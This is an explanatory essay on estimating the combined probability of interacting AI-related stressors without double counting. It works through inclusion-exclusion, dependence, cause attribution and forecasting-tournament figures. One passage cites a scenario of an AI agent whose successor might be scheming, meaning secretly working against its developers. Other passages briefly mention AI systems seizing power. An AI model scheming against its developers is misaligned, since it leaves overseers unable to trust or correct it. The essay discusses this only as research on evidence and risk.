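# Estimating the probabilities of interacting AI risks without double counting

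## What double counting is and the probability needed to see it

Forecasts of harm from artificial intelligence (AI) rarely depend on a single event. AI could put many people out of work within a few years. It could also contribute to a war, strain electricity supplies, or spread through countries whose governments and courts already work badly. Each of these is a stressor, a condition or event that can contribute to serious harm. The serious harm is the outcome. A forecaster who wants one overall figure has to combine the probabilities of stressors that cause, worsen or offset one another, and can easily make the mistake of double counting, which means including the same thing in the estimate more than once.

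An invented example shows how large the error from double counting can be. Suppose that over ten years a labour shock has a probability of 20%, conflict 10%, an energy shortage 25% and institutional failure 30%. If the four are independent, the chance that none of them happens is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.75 × 0.7, or 37.8%, so the chance of at least one is 62.2%. Adding the four probabilities gives 85%, which is 22.8 percentage points too high because the sum counts each future with two or more stressors once for every stressor in it.

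The 85% is the expected number of stressors in a decade, not a probability. Over many such decades, an average of 0.85 stressors would occur per decade. Adding a fifth stressor at 20% would bring the sum to 105%, which is too high for a probability but fine for an average count.

Adding probabilities is sometimes acceptable. In *Cut Set Summation*, a manual page for its reliability software, PTC accepts the sum as an approximation when failure probabilities are small, but warns that it can exceed 1 when they are larger. For two independent events at 1% each, the sum is 2% and the true probability that at least one occurs is 1.99%. That error is negligible, but the error for stressors at 20% or 30% is not.

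### Marginal, joint and conditional probability

The 20% for a labour shock is a marginal probability, which is the probability of one event regardless of whether the others happen. A joint probability is the probability that two or more events all happen. The at-least-one probability is the probability that one or more of the events happens, also called the probability of their union.

The conditional probability of A given B is the probability of event A once we know that event B has happened. Orloff and Bloom's MIT course notes, *Conditional Probability, Independence and Bayes' Theorem*, explain it by considering only the cases in which B happens and finding the share in which A also happens.

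P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

Multiplying both sides by P(B) turns this into a rule for joint probabilities, P(A and B) = P(A given B) × P(B), which holds for any two events as long as B is possible. The shortcut P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) holds only when the events are independent, meaning that learning that one happened doesn't change the probability of the other. Orloff and Bloom use the example of drawing a single playing card. One card in thirteen is an ace, and so is one heart in thirteen, so "ace" and "heart" are independent. A quarter of the deck is hearts, but half of the red cards are, so "heart" and "red" are dependent. Two events are dependent if learning that one happened either raises or lowers the probability of the other.

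The correction for overlap goes by the name of inclusion-exclusion. For two events it is short:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

With four events, the forecaster adds the four marginals, subtracts the joint probabilities of all six pairs, adds back those of the four triples because subtracting the pairs removes too much, and subtracts the probability that all four happen. In the example, under independence, that is 85% − 26% + 3.35% − 0.15%, which again comes to 62.2%. The independence assumption supplies eleven joint probabilities that the forecaster never estimated.

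### One pair worked through

The marginal probabilities of the labour shock and institutional failure sum to 50%. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%, and the chance of at least one is 44%.

Now suppose that the probability of institutional failure given a labour shock is 36%, another illustrative figure, while its marginal probability is still 30%. The chance of both becomes 0.2 × 0.36, or 7.2%, and the chance of at least one falls to 42.8%.

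| Futures out of 1,000 | Independent | 36% given a labour shock |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 72 |
| Labour shock only | 140 | 128 |
| Institutional failure only | 240 | 228 |
| Neither | 560 | 572 |
| At least one | 440 | 428 |

With the marginals unchanged, positive dependence makes it more likely that stressors occur together and less likely that any occurs at all. The total of 500 occurrences (200 labour shocks and 300 institutional failures) is fixed, so the more often both occur in the same future, the fewer futures have at least one. The same tendency holds for all four stressors and their 850 occurrences, although one can construct unusual exceptions with three or more events.

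Negative dependence raises the chance that at least one event happens. If an energy shortage slowed the spread of AI so much that no labour shock could happen in the same decade, the chance of at least one of the two would be 45%, the sum of their probabilities, compared with 40% if they were independent. Adding the probabilities is correct only when, as here, the events can't both happen.

The condition about unchanged marginals is important because a forecaster may not meet it when she learns of a new link. If institutional failure has a probability of 30% overall and 36% with a labour shock, it must have a probability of 28.5% without one, because 0.2 × 36% + 0.8 × 28.5% = 30%. But a forecaster who has just learned that labour shocks damage institutions may keep 30% for futures without a labour shock and raise the figure only for futures with one. Her marginal for institutional failure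 then rises to 31.2%, and the chance of at least one of the two events stays at 44%. The new link lowers that chance only if her original 30% already allowed for it, and forecasters seldom write down whether it did.

The 36% also doesn't show what causes what. The same table gives a 24% chance of a labour shock given institutional failure (72 futures out of 300), up from 20%. The joint probability would be the same if job losses weakened institutions, if weak institutions handled automation badly, or if a common driver (a cause that both share) produced both.

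### Four forms of double counting

Overlap between events is the form that inclusion-exclusion repairs. There are three others, and arithmetic on the marginals will not catch them.

- The same future: a forecaster adds 20% for a labour shock to 30% for institutional failure, so every future with both goes in twice.
- The same causal route: layoffs set off unrest that brings down a government, and the forecaster enters that chain under "labour" and again under "institutions".
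- The same loss: a conflict cuts off fuel, and the forecaster charges the lost output in full to the conflict and in full to the energy shortage.
- The same evidence: two reports of coming layoffs each push the estimate up, though both rest on one survey.

A causal route can be counted twice when the risk headings are vague. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe (the destruction of humanity's long-term potential) over the next century at about 1 in 10 from "unaligned artificial intelligence" and about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. MichaelA, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, could not tell what the AI figure covered. He listed five possibilities, from systems that seize power to systems that destabilise nuclear strategy as a by-product of their ordinary work. A nuclear war that starts in that last way could be counted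 under AI, nuclear war, both or neither. This makes little difference to Ord's total, because his nuclear estimate is a hundredth of his AI estimate, but it can matter more when the estimates are similar in size, as in the running example. *Compound existential risk*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, describes a similar case in which climate change might raise international tensions and so trigger an AI race. It is unclear whether that risk should be counted under climate change or AI.

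A public health example shows the double counting of losses most clearly. Our World in Data's *Why isn't it possible to sum up the death toll* (2023) works through five hypothetical deaths among people with several risk factors. Removing hepatitis C would have prevented 60% of the deaths, and so would removing smoking. Removing both would have prevented 80%, not the 120% obtained by adding the two. At least two of the five people are counted twice, because removing either factor would have saved them. It also doesn't follow that 20% of deaths are unexplained if one factor accounts for 50% and another for 30%.

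*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that expected losses, unlike probabilities, can be added without assuming independence, provided that no loss appears in two components. Dependence changes the chance that severe losses occur together, but not the expected total. The paper adds a serious caveat that interactions can change the losses themselves. An energy shortage, for example, probably causes greater losses during a war. Each loss therefore has to be estimated for the interacting system, not taken from a scenario with only one stressor.

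Repeated evidence is the hardest form to spot because each piece seems credible on its own. Orloff and Bloom mention the familiar experience of hearing a "fact" from several people and then learning that they all got it from one source. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 50% probability, then reads a report that is three times as likely to appear if the event is coming as if it is not. She should raise her estimate to 75%. A second such report should raise it to 90% if it is separate evidence, but leave it at 75% if it only repeats the first.

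AI researchers face the problem of double counting in their own work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) imagines an AI agent that writes ten papers, each with evidence that its successor is not scheming (that is, not secretly working against its developers). Anyone who treats the papers as ten independent findings will be overconfident, since they may share errors, and human reviewers with a shared bias may miss the same error each time. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) reports on a model that weighs many indicators of consciousness in AI systems. The model treats related indicators as independent once the state of the broader feature above them is known. Its developers call this assumption unrealistic and compare the danger to Wittgenstein's example of a man who buys a second copy of the same newspaper to check a story in the first. They kept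 the assumption partly because the correlations are hard to specify and the extra parameters would increase the risk of overfitting. That choice seems defensible, but it probably makes the results overstate the strength of the evidence.

### Missing the joint events

A forecaster trying to avoid double counting can make the opposite error of assuming independence and undercounting joint events. In the worked pair, assuming independence gives 60 futures with both stressors instead of the actual 72, which misses one in six. The gap can be much larger with more events. Under independence, the probability of all four stressors together is 0.15%, but the marginal probabilities alone allow anything up to 10% (the Fréchet upper bound, which holds under any dependence).

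*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example of the same problem. Suppose ten safety techniques each fail 10% of the time, and disaster requires all ten to fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of disaster is one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, so that all ten techniques always fail together, the chance is 10%, the same as with only one technique.

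Assuming that failures are independent when they are positively dependent makes the estimate too low if harm requires all of them, and usually too high if one is enough. Engineers know the second case from fault trees, diagrams that trace a system failure back to the combinations of component failures that can produce it. *Fault Tree Analysis (FTA)*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, gives the same formula that produced the 62.2%, one minus the product of the chances that each combination does not occur. It treats the answer as an upper-bound approximation because the combinations often share components and so are not independent.

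*Beyond Simple Existential Risk* objects that writing about catastrophe also treats AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war as nearly separate hazards, each with its own probability. The objection is fair, but it leaves open how strongly the hazards depend on one another, which we would need to know to estimate their joint probability.

### What "overall risk" can mean

Some disagreements about the total arise because people are estimating different things. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) notes that writers use "risk" for an unwanted event, its cause and its probability, among other things. In the running example, "overall risk" might mean the probability that at least one stressor occurs, which is 62.2% under independence, or the probability that two or more occur together, which is about 19.8% under independence. It might also mean the probability of serious harm. To calculate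 that, the forecaster needs more than the four marginal probabilities. They also need the probability of serious harm under each combination of stressors, including the one in which none occurs.

The distinction matters because dependence can move these probabilities in opposite directions. If most of the harm comes from stressors that pile up, stronger positive dependence can raise the probability of the outcome while lowering the probability that at least one stressor occurs.

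Sienicki and Sienicki avoid overlap by splitting permanent disaster into two branches, one that includes a civilisation-scale catastrophe and one that does not, such as a gradual loss of human influence. The probability of the catastrophe branch is the chance of the catastrophe times the chance of permanent disaster given the catastrophe. No future can belong to both branches, so their probabilities can be added without double counting, even if the mechanisms behind them interact. They also warn against using an expected loss in place of the probability of a catastrophe, which is a different quantity.

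### Conjunctive and disjunctive models

To estimate the outcome's probability, a forecaster must also decide how the stressors combine to produce it. EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* describes the two simplest structures. In a conjunctive model, disaster requires every condition to hold, so its probability is at most that of the least likely condition. In a disjunctive model, any one condition is enough, so the probability of disaster is at least that of the most likely condition. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, modelled the risk from power-seeking AI as a conjunction of six conditions, while Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, modelled the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with broadly human-level abilities) as a disjunction.

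Both structures invite a characteristic mistake about dependence. A disjunctive modeller may add up overlapping routes. A conjunctive modeller may multiply marginals where the rule calls for conditional probabilities. Six conditions with marginals of 50% multiply to 1.6%, but if each after the first has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the true figure is about 16%. (These numbers are invented too.)

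Real cases mix the two, as the EA Forum entry says. The outcome might follow from conflict alone, or from a labour shock and institutional failure together. Its probability would then be the probability of conflict, plus the probability that the labour shock and institutional failure both occur, minus the probability that all three occur. Whether a risk is conjunctive or disjunctive also depends on the level of description. *AI doom is not only disjunctive* argues that disaster from a particular AGI project is conjunctive and relatively unlikely, while disaster from at least one of many projects over time is disjunctive and more likely.

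*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) sets out a procedure in which assessors break a scenario into steps, estimate a probability or conditional probability for each step, and combine the estimates along the pathway. When they find a meaningful interaction between risks, they log it as a new scenario. This is a sensible way to avoid missing joint events. But if the old scenarios already include the futures in which the risks interact, adding up the probabilities in the log counts those futures more than once, unless the assessors first exclude them from the old scenarios.

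## Defining the stressors and the outcome

A 20% chance of a "labour shock" means little unless people who dispute the figure could later agree on whether the shock happened. A usable definition has a measure, a threshold, a place and a period. A study from Open Nuclear Network (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts) how likely it was that incidents involving nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert answered 5% and the median superforecaster 1%.

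Even definitions this clear are easy to misuse. In 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast catastrophes and tried to persuade one another in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The superforecasters gave a median probability of 1.83% that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before the end of 2050. That is roughly 800 million deaths, eighty times the threshold in the other study, yet it received the higher probability. Any war that passes the larger threshold also passes the smaller one, so a consistent forecaster could hardly give both answers. The tournament's deadline was five years later, but that explains only a little of the gap. The answers came from different panels two years apart, and taking figures for different stressors from different studies risks the same kind of inconsistency.

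The running example covers one large country from the start of 2027 to the end of 2036. The thresholds below, like the probabilities, are illustrative.

| Stressor | What has to happen | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Labour shock | The share of people aged 25 to 54 in work falls by at least 5 percentage points within two years | 20% |
| Conflict | Fighting between the country's forces and another state's kills at least 1,000 people in a calendar year | 10% |
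| Energy shortage | Compulsory power cuts leave at least 1% of a year's electricity demand unmet | 25% |
| Institutional failure | The country's score on a named rule-of-law index falls at least 15% below its 2026 level and stays there for two years | 30% |

We count the outcome as having occurred if, in at least one two-year period of the decade, deaths exceed the number expected from earlier death rates by at least 1% of the population.

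These definitions specify what happens, regardless of cause. Power cuts count towards an "energy shortage" whether they come from a drought, data centres or an enemy's missiles. Excluding wartime cuts to avoid double counting would make the 25% refer to a narrower event, and the joint probability would leave out the futures with both a war and a blackout.

The ten-year period also means that a labour shock in 2027 and a war in 2036 count as both stressors happening. If the two are independent, both happen within the decade in 2% of futures. If each is also equally likely to begin at any time in the decade, they begin within a year of each other in only 19% of those futures, or about 0.4% of all futures. If the harm depends on the two coinciding, the forecaster should define a shorter window for the pair.

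### Standing conditions and energy limits

Institutional failure is the hardest of the four to define as an event, because weak institutions are usually a condition that a country already has. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) cites an index on which the rule of law declined in 68% of 143 countries and jurisdictions in 2025. If any decline counted as failure, most of them would have failed in a single year. The threshold therefore has to be a large, lasting fall. But a country whose courts have barely worked for decades may never meet that threshold, because its score has little further to fall. A labour shock may do the most damage in such a country.

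It is better to record the country's existing weakness as background and count only further deterioration as a stressor. The forecaster then estimates every probability given that background, and the 30% refers to further deterioration. If the existing weakness counted as a stressor, its probability would be 100%, and so would the probability of at least one stressor, whatever happened to the other three.

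A limit on energy supply can disrupt society or slow AI. Power cuts close factories and hospitals. A shortage of grid connections for new data centres may leave everyone else's supply untouched while slowing the automation that would have caused a labour shock. If one definition covers both, two strong effects can cancel out. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the 25% consisted of blackouts, after which a labour shock had a probability of 30%, and half of limits on data centres, after which it had a probability of 10%. The average is 20%, the same as the marginal probability, so the forecaster would wrongly conclude that energy limits are unrelated to labour shocks.

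The definition in the table covers only power cuts. If limits on data centres would change the answer, the forecaster should either add them as a fifth stressor or allow for them when estimating the labour shock.

### Sixteen combinations

Four events that each either happen or don't give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 16, combinations. Every future falls into exactly one of them. Under independence, 10,000 futures divide up like this:

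| | No energy shortage or institutional failure | Energy shortage only | Institutional failure only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labour shock or conflict | 3,780 | 1,260 | 1,620 | 540 |
| Labour shock only | 945 | 315 | 405 | 135 |
| Conflict only | 420 | 140 | 180 | 60 |
| Labour shock and conflict | 105 | 35 | 45 | 15 |

This avoids counting any future twice, because a future with both a war and a blackout sits in only one cell. The 62.2% chance of at least one stressor is the total of every cell except the top left one. The marginals can still be found by adding cells, and the eight cells with a labour shock add up to 2,000. If the stressors are dependent, the numbers in the cells change, but the cells still can't overlap.

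To get the probability of the outcome, the forecaster multiplies each cell's probability by the probability of serious harm in that cell, then adds the results. Suppose serious harm has a probability of 1% with no stressor, 4% with one, 15% with two and 40% with three or four. These figures are again illustrative, and a real estimate would give each cell its own. The total is about 5.8%. Futures with two or more stressors make up less than a fifth of all futures but account for about 64% of that risk. It is easy to forget the 1% in the first cell, which covers every catastrophe that has nothing to do with the four stressors.

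The probability of harm in each cell must apply to the whole combination of stressors, because adding separate probabilities for job losses and failed institutions would still double count any path to harm that involves both. The grid also leaves out how severe the stressors are and the order in which they occur. It grows quickly, since ten stressors that are each present or absent give 1,024 combinations, and four stressors with three levels of severity give 81.

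### Lists that overlap

Published lists of risks rarely divide the future in this way. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a large catalogue of risks from AI, has many overlapping entries (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*). Its taxonomy has 24 headings in seven domains. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on those headings. The survey was a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and see one another's reasoning. For 18 of the 24 headings, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more if current practices continue.

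The probabilities of eighteen risks, each with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, sum to 180%. Treating the risks as independent still gives a more than 80% chance of at least one catastrophe. Neither calculation is valid, because the risk headings overlap. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* includes weapons development and cyber-offence under "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", but also has a separate heading for cyberattacks and weapon development. "Competitive dynamics" covers races that lead developers to release unsafe systems, and "governance failure" covers oversight too weak to manage AI risks. A single attack with an AI-designed pathogen could come under all four headings. This overlap is not a fault in a catalogue, which is supposed to be complete, or in a study meant to rank priorities.

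The study's definition of catastrophe creates another overlap. It includes more than a million deaths and more than $100 billion in damage, but also intangible harms such as the collapse of democratic norms. A forecaster who used it as the outcome in the running example would count a severe enough institutional failure as both stressor and outcome. The $100 billion threshold is far below the Persuasion Tournament's, which is the death of 10% of humanity, so the 10% figures here don't contradict the tournament superforecasters' estimate of 0.01% for a catastrophe from AI by 2030.

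The percentages in the Global Risks Report 2026 are shares of survey respondents, not probabilities. The World Economic Forum asked respondents which risk was most likely to set off a global crisis in 2026. Geoeconomic confrontation (states using tariffs, sanctions and similar tools against one another) was chosen by 18%, and armed conflict between states by 14%. Together, 32% of respondents chose one of the two, but this doesn't mean that the risks have probabilities of 18% and 14%, or that the chance of a crisis from one or the other is 32%. The shares could be the same whether respondents all thought both risks very likely or all thought both unlikely.

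The report also calls the two risks "closely interlinked", since escalation in one affects the other, and its respondents listed armed conflict among the risks that geoeconomic confrontation affects most. A trade war that escalates into armed conflict falls under both risks. These links help a forecaster decide which interactions to model, but the probabilities have to come from another source.

### Which cause gets the catastrophe

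The forecaster can calculate the total probability of catastrophe from the 16 combinations without deciding which stressor caused it. Many readers will also want a figure for each cause, and to provide one the forecaster needs a rule for catastrophes with several causes.

Suppose a labour shock brings down a government, the new rulers start a war, and the war kills 2% of the population. Suppose also that such chains are the only route to catastrophe and have a probability of 3%.

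| Rule | Labour shock | Institutional failure | Conflict | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cause | 3% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Immediate cause | 0% | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| Necessary cause | 3% | 3% | 3% | 9% |
| Equal shares | 1% | 1% | 1% | 3% |

Deaths by cause add up to total deaths in national statistics when each death is assigned one underlying cause. Our World in Data's *Causes of Death* (2023) presents estimates that follow this rule, and acknowledges that it is a simplification because several conditions often contribute to a death. MEASURE Evaluation's *Lesson 4* gives a life table based on the deaths of Costa Rican males in 1960, in which 7,230 of every 100,000 boys die before their first birthday. Diarrhoea accounts for 1,740 of these deaths, cancer for 6, cardiovascular disease for 55 and all other causes for 5,428. These figures sum to 7,229, one less than the total because of rounding.

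Each single-cause rule has a drawback. Attributing deaths to their immediate cause makes labour shocks look harmless, because people die in a resulting war and not from unemployment. Attributing deaths to their first cause requires the forecaster to decide how far back to look, and sometimes there is no first cause. For example, the World Economic Forum describes a vicious cycle in which geoeconomic confrontation weakens international institutions, and weaker institutions make governments more willing to confront one another.

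A necessary cause is one without which the catastrophe would not have happened. This is probably the best rule for deciding what to prevent, but the figures it gives for different causes can't be added. The sum is too high when several causes were each necessary, as in the table, and can be too low when none was. Vivarium Research's *Cause of death selection* imagines someone with five serious chronic conditions. Curing any one of them might not have kept the patient alive for another ten years, so by a ten-year test none of them caused the death. The page argues that death certificates make more sense if the test is whether the person would have died at that instant without the condition.

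The Persuasion Tournament's nuclear question used a test of this kind. Deaths counted if nuclear weapons caused them directly or if the catastrophe would have been extremely unlikely without the substantial involvement of nuclear weapons in the year before, so deaths in a nuclear winter counted. The test does not exclude a nuclear war that AI systems set off. If forecasters applied the same test to AI, deaths in such a war would count as both nuclear and AI deaths.

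Assigning each cause a share of the outcome keeps the sum correct but requires weights, and equal thirds are hard to defend when one cause contributed most. One tournament question used fractions to express uncertainty about the cause rather than shared responsibility. Bridget Williams, writing with the institute, explains that an outbreak would count as 0.3 of a laboratory escape if experts gave a 30% chance that it came from a laboratory.

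Mixing the rules is worse than using one imperfect rule consistently. If a forecaster assigns AI catastrophes by first cause and nuclear catastrophes by immediate cause, she counts a nuclear war started by AI twice. If she swaps the rules, she doesn't count it at all.

### The Persuasion Tournament's sums and totals

The tournament is a rare case of the same group estimating both the risk from each cause and the total risk. Rose Hadshar, also writing with the institute, gives the superforecasters' median estimates for 2100. A catastrophe means more than 10% of humans die within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people remain.

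| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | 1.8% | 0.012% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear | 4% | 0.074% |
| Non-anthropogenic (not caused by humans) | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Sum of the causes | 7.98% | 0.47% |
| Total, from a separate question | 9.05% | 1% |

The total probability is higher than the sum of the separate risks' probabilities, by about one percentage point for catastrophe, and is more than twice the sum for extinction, even though overlap between the risks should make the sum larger than the total.

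One likely reason is that the list of causes is incomplete. It has no heading for a conventional world war, for instance, or for a technology not yet invented. Another is that these are medians, which need not add up even when every forecaster is consistent. For example, three forecasters might consider two causes, AI and nuclear war, that can't both occur. The first gives 1% to each cause, for a total of 2%. The second gives 1% to AI and 10% to nuclear war, and the third gives the reverse, so both have totals of 11%. The median for each cause is 1%, but the median total is 11%. The means do add up, at 4% for each cause and 8% for the total.

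This effect is strongest when forecasters worry about different things. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, said that beliefs about the various risks were correlated. If forecasters ranked in the same order on every risk, the same person would be the median forecaster for each one and the medians would add up. The correlation therefore makes it less likely that medians explain the whole gap, though we would need the individual forecasts to be sure. Another complication is that the biological figures come from a survey after the tournament that not everyone completed.

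Median forecasts may not sum to 100% even when the options are mutually exclusive by design. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked which actor would be the first to use a nuclear weapon against a nuclear-armed adversary or its ally by 2030, with "This will not occur" as one of the answers. The superforecasters' medians sum to 99.5%, those of the nuclear experts to about 98%, and those of the general existential-risk experts to almost 101%. The superforecasters put the chance of any such use at only 2.7%, so even an error of half a percentage point matters.

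Adding the experts' figures is even riskier, because the medians for AI and nuclear weapons come from two separate groups of specialists, while the total comes from all the experts together. Karger put the experts' total for catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The median AI expert gave 12% for AI and the median nuclear expert gave 8% for nuclear weapons, which add up to 20% without pandemics. It is also unclear whether to prefer the experts' 20% or the superforecasters' 9%, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025.

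### Building up or starting from the total

A forecaster can build the estimate up from causes or estimate the total first and then split it. Engineers have tools for both approaches. Jackson and colleagues explain that an event tree starts from an initiating event and branches into what might follow, while a fault tree works in the opposite direction.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, estimate risk from the bottom up. They divide a domain such as cybercrime by attacker, target and method of attack, and choose the most relevant combinations. For each one, they estimate how often an attack begins, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage follows. Critics can then dispute specific estimates at each step. But the total omits the risk from any scenario they leave out, and they don't claim that the method works for diffuse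 risks with effects that cascade over time. Their example is labour market disruption, one of the four stressors here.

Starting from the total allows for causes that nobody has listed, which may be why the tournament's totals were higher than its sums. But a bare figure like 9% gives readers little to check. People's answers may also change when someone splits a question into parts, so the two approaches can disagree for reasons unrelated to the risk.

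In the Ragnarök question series on the forecasting site Metaculus, forecasters estimate the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100, and then the chance that, if one occurs, it will be due to a particular cause such as AI. Multiplying the two gives the estimated probability of a catastrophe from that cause. Whether the estimates for different causes can be added depends on how the questions are worded. In *some global catastrophic risk estimates*, an EA Forum discussion of the Metaculus forecasts, one contributor pointed out that a nuclear catastrophe in 2030 and an engineered pandemic in 2060 could both happen. The questions appeared to cover any catastrophe by 2100, not only the first, so the causes didn't exclude one another. Asking for the main cause of the first catastrophe would fix this, provided that "none of these" is among the answers.

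## The polycrisis idea and its critics

The grid of sixteen combinations can represent any pattern of dependence, but the forecaster must still choose which interactions to estimate separately. Four stressors make six pairs, and one can tell a plausible story about how the stressors in each pair interact. Writers on the "polycrisis" have collected many such stories, but their critics reply that these prove very little.

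The French thinker Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern introduced the word "polycrisis" in 1999. Jean-Claude Juncker, then president of the European Commission, used it in 2016 to describe the refugee crisis, Brexit and Europe's financial troubles. It became widely known after the historian Adam Tooze took it up and the World Economic Forum featured it at Davos in January 2023. Tooze's *Welcome to the world of the polycrisis* (2022) described different kinds of shocks that interact so that the whole is more overwhelming than the sum of its parts.

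In *Polycrisis*, Michael Lawrence and his colleagues at the Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre, turned this into a definition. They describe a global polycrisis as crises in several global systems that have become causally entangled and so significantly damage humanity's prospects. Together, the crises do more harm than they would separately. Crises that coincide by chance don't qualify. The running example covers a single country, so it can't contain a global polycrisis, but the same mechanisms could link its four stressors.

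### Stresses, triggers and three routes between crises

Lawrence, Shipman and Collins (2025), in *Global Systemic Stresses*, separate slow stresses from fast triggers. A stress builds up over years or decades and weakens a system's ability to recover. A trigger unfolds in seconds to weeks and tips the weakened system into crisis. In the Covid-19 pandemic, the trigger was the virus's jump to humans, while the stresses included growing contact between people and animals, fast global transport and poorly equipped hospitals. (A stress in this sense is not the same as a stressor. The weak courts that a country already has are a stress, and their further collapse is one of the four stressors.)

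Crises in different systems can be connected through common stresses, domino effects and feedback loops.

A common stress weakens several systems at once. Lawrence and colleagues list the spread of AI as one of 14 global stresses. They expect it to displace workers, feed an arms race between great powers, spread misinformation that erodes trust in institutions, and put pressure on energy supplies. These effects cover all four stressors. Suppose that AI spreads fast in half of futures and slowly in the other half.

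| | AI spreads fast | AI spreads slowly | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour shock | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Conflict | 14% | 6% | 10% |
| Energy shortage | 35% | 15% | 25% |
| Institutional failure | 42% | 18% | 30% |

Suppose also that the stressors are independent once we know how fast AI spreads. A labour shock and institutional failure then both occur in 12.6% of the fast futures and 1.8% of the slow ones, or 7.2% overall. This matches the joint probability in the earlier worked pair, where institutional failure had a probability of 36% given a labour shock, even though in this version job losses do not damage institutions. A forecaster who allows for how fast AI spreads and then raises the probability of institutional failure again "because of the labour shock" has probably counted the same link twice.

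In a domino effect, one crisis sets off another. Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted gas and oil flows and caused an acute energy crisis, and a war could do the same to the country in the example. The forecaster needs to estimate the probability of an energy shortage given a conflict and check that the shortage would fall within the same decade.

Two crises can each make the other worse. Mass unemployment might bring leaders to power who weaken the courts and cut the country off from trade, which then eliminates more jobs. The grid can't show this feedback loop because it records only whether each stressor happens during the decade. The first crisis's effect on the chance of the second changes the joint probability. Later effects make both crises deeper or longer, so they belong in the probability of serious harm.

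The Cascade Institute's list is a good place to look for candidate links, but it doesn't give their strength. Twelve of the 14 stresses affect the economy and only four affect energy, but Lawrence and colleagues warn that such counts don't measure how much stress a system is under.

### Two claims inside "worse than the sum of its parts"

The definition compares the actual harm with the harm in a world whose systems are less connected. Nobody can observe that world. To make the comparison testable, a forecaster can split it into two claims about this one:

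- Co-occurrence: the stressors happen together more often than they would if they had the same marginal probabilities but were independent.
- Severity: when stressors coincide, they add more to the probability of serious harm than the sum of what each adds alone.

Either claim can be true without the other. The illustrative harm figures for the sixteen combinations already reflect the severity claim. The probability of serious harm is 1% with no stressor and 4% with one, so each stressor alone adds 3 percentage points. Two stressors would give 7% if their effects added up, but the assumed figure is 15%. The table below shows the probability of the outcome with and without each claim, using the fast and slow spread of AI as the source of dependence.

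| | Effects simply add up | Coinciding stressors do extra harm |
|---|---|---|
| Independent stressors | 3.55% | 5.8% |
| Stressors linked by the spread of AI | 3.55% | 6.2% |

No form of dependence could change the first column, because each stressor there adds 3 points regardless of the others. The total depends only on the average number of stressors per decade, which stays at 0.85. Co-occurrence affects the outcome only if the severity claim, or its opposite, is also true. In this example, the extra harm adds about 2.2 points and the dependence about 0.4. Stronger dependence would add more, but a forecaster with limited time might do better to study how harm grows when two stressors coincide than to refine the estimate of their correlation.

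The common driver also lowers the chance of at least one stressor from 62.2% to 59.2% and raises the chance of two or more from 19.8% to 21.3%.

### A vague word and few measurements

In *So you're worried about a polycrisis*, Drezner accepts that a more interconnected world may be vulnerable to an interconnected catastrophe. But he doubts that the concept of a polycrisis is useful, and thinks much of it reduces to worries about climate change, which are real but concern a single problem.

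Some of the vagueness comes from two uses of the word. Lähde, in *The polycrisis*, distinguishes "a" polycrisis, meaning any set of interconnected crises, such as the financial and food crises of 2008, from "the" polycrisis, meaning the present period of history. People who use the word in different senses misunderstand one another. Lähde defends the word for the present period but leaves open whether the general concept adds anything to existing tools. A forecaster needs the general concept, because a historical period has no threshold or deadline and so can't have a probability. Lawrence concedes that the label is underdefined and often used loosely, and his answer is to define it better.

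*More than a buzzword* (2026), a study of 50 experts, suggests that people who use the term "polycrisis" share a core meaning. The researchers asked the experts to rank 33 statements, grouped people whose rankings were similar, and interviewed them. They found four ways of understanding the term. All the experts agreed that a polycrisis spills across sectors and borders, and all rejected the idea that the word is just a buzzword. That last result is weak evidence, because the researchers had chosen people who already worked with the concept. The experts disagreed about what drives a polycrisis, which is what a forecaster most needs to know. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *New study ahead of Davos* (2026) presents the term as helpful to decision-makers if they use it with care.

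Drezner's more damaging objection is that warnings of a polycrisis assume powerful, harmful feedback effects "that may not actually exist". The best evidence for this comes from researchers who take the concept seriously. In *Characterizing the Global Polycrisis*, Rakowski, Schaan and colleagues (2025) scanned 2,299 publications and analysed the 59 that examined three or more global crises in some depth. Of the 22 that defined or described the polycrisis, 14 mentioned entanglement and 11 mentioned effects that amplify one another or cascade. But most of the 59 publications only described the interactions in narrative form, a handful mapped them, and one used a simulation model. Authors mostly identified drivers through their own interpretation. The reviewers conclude that researchers agree on entanglement but rarely investigate it.

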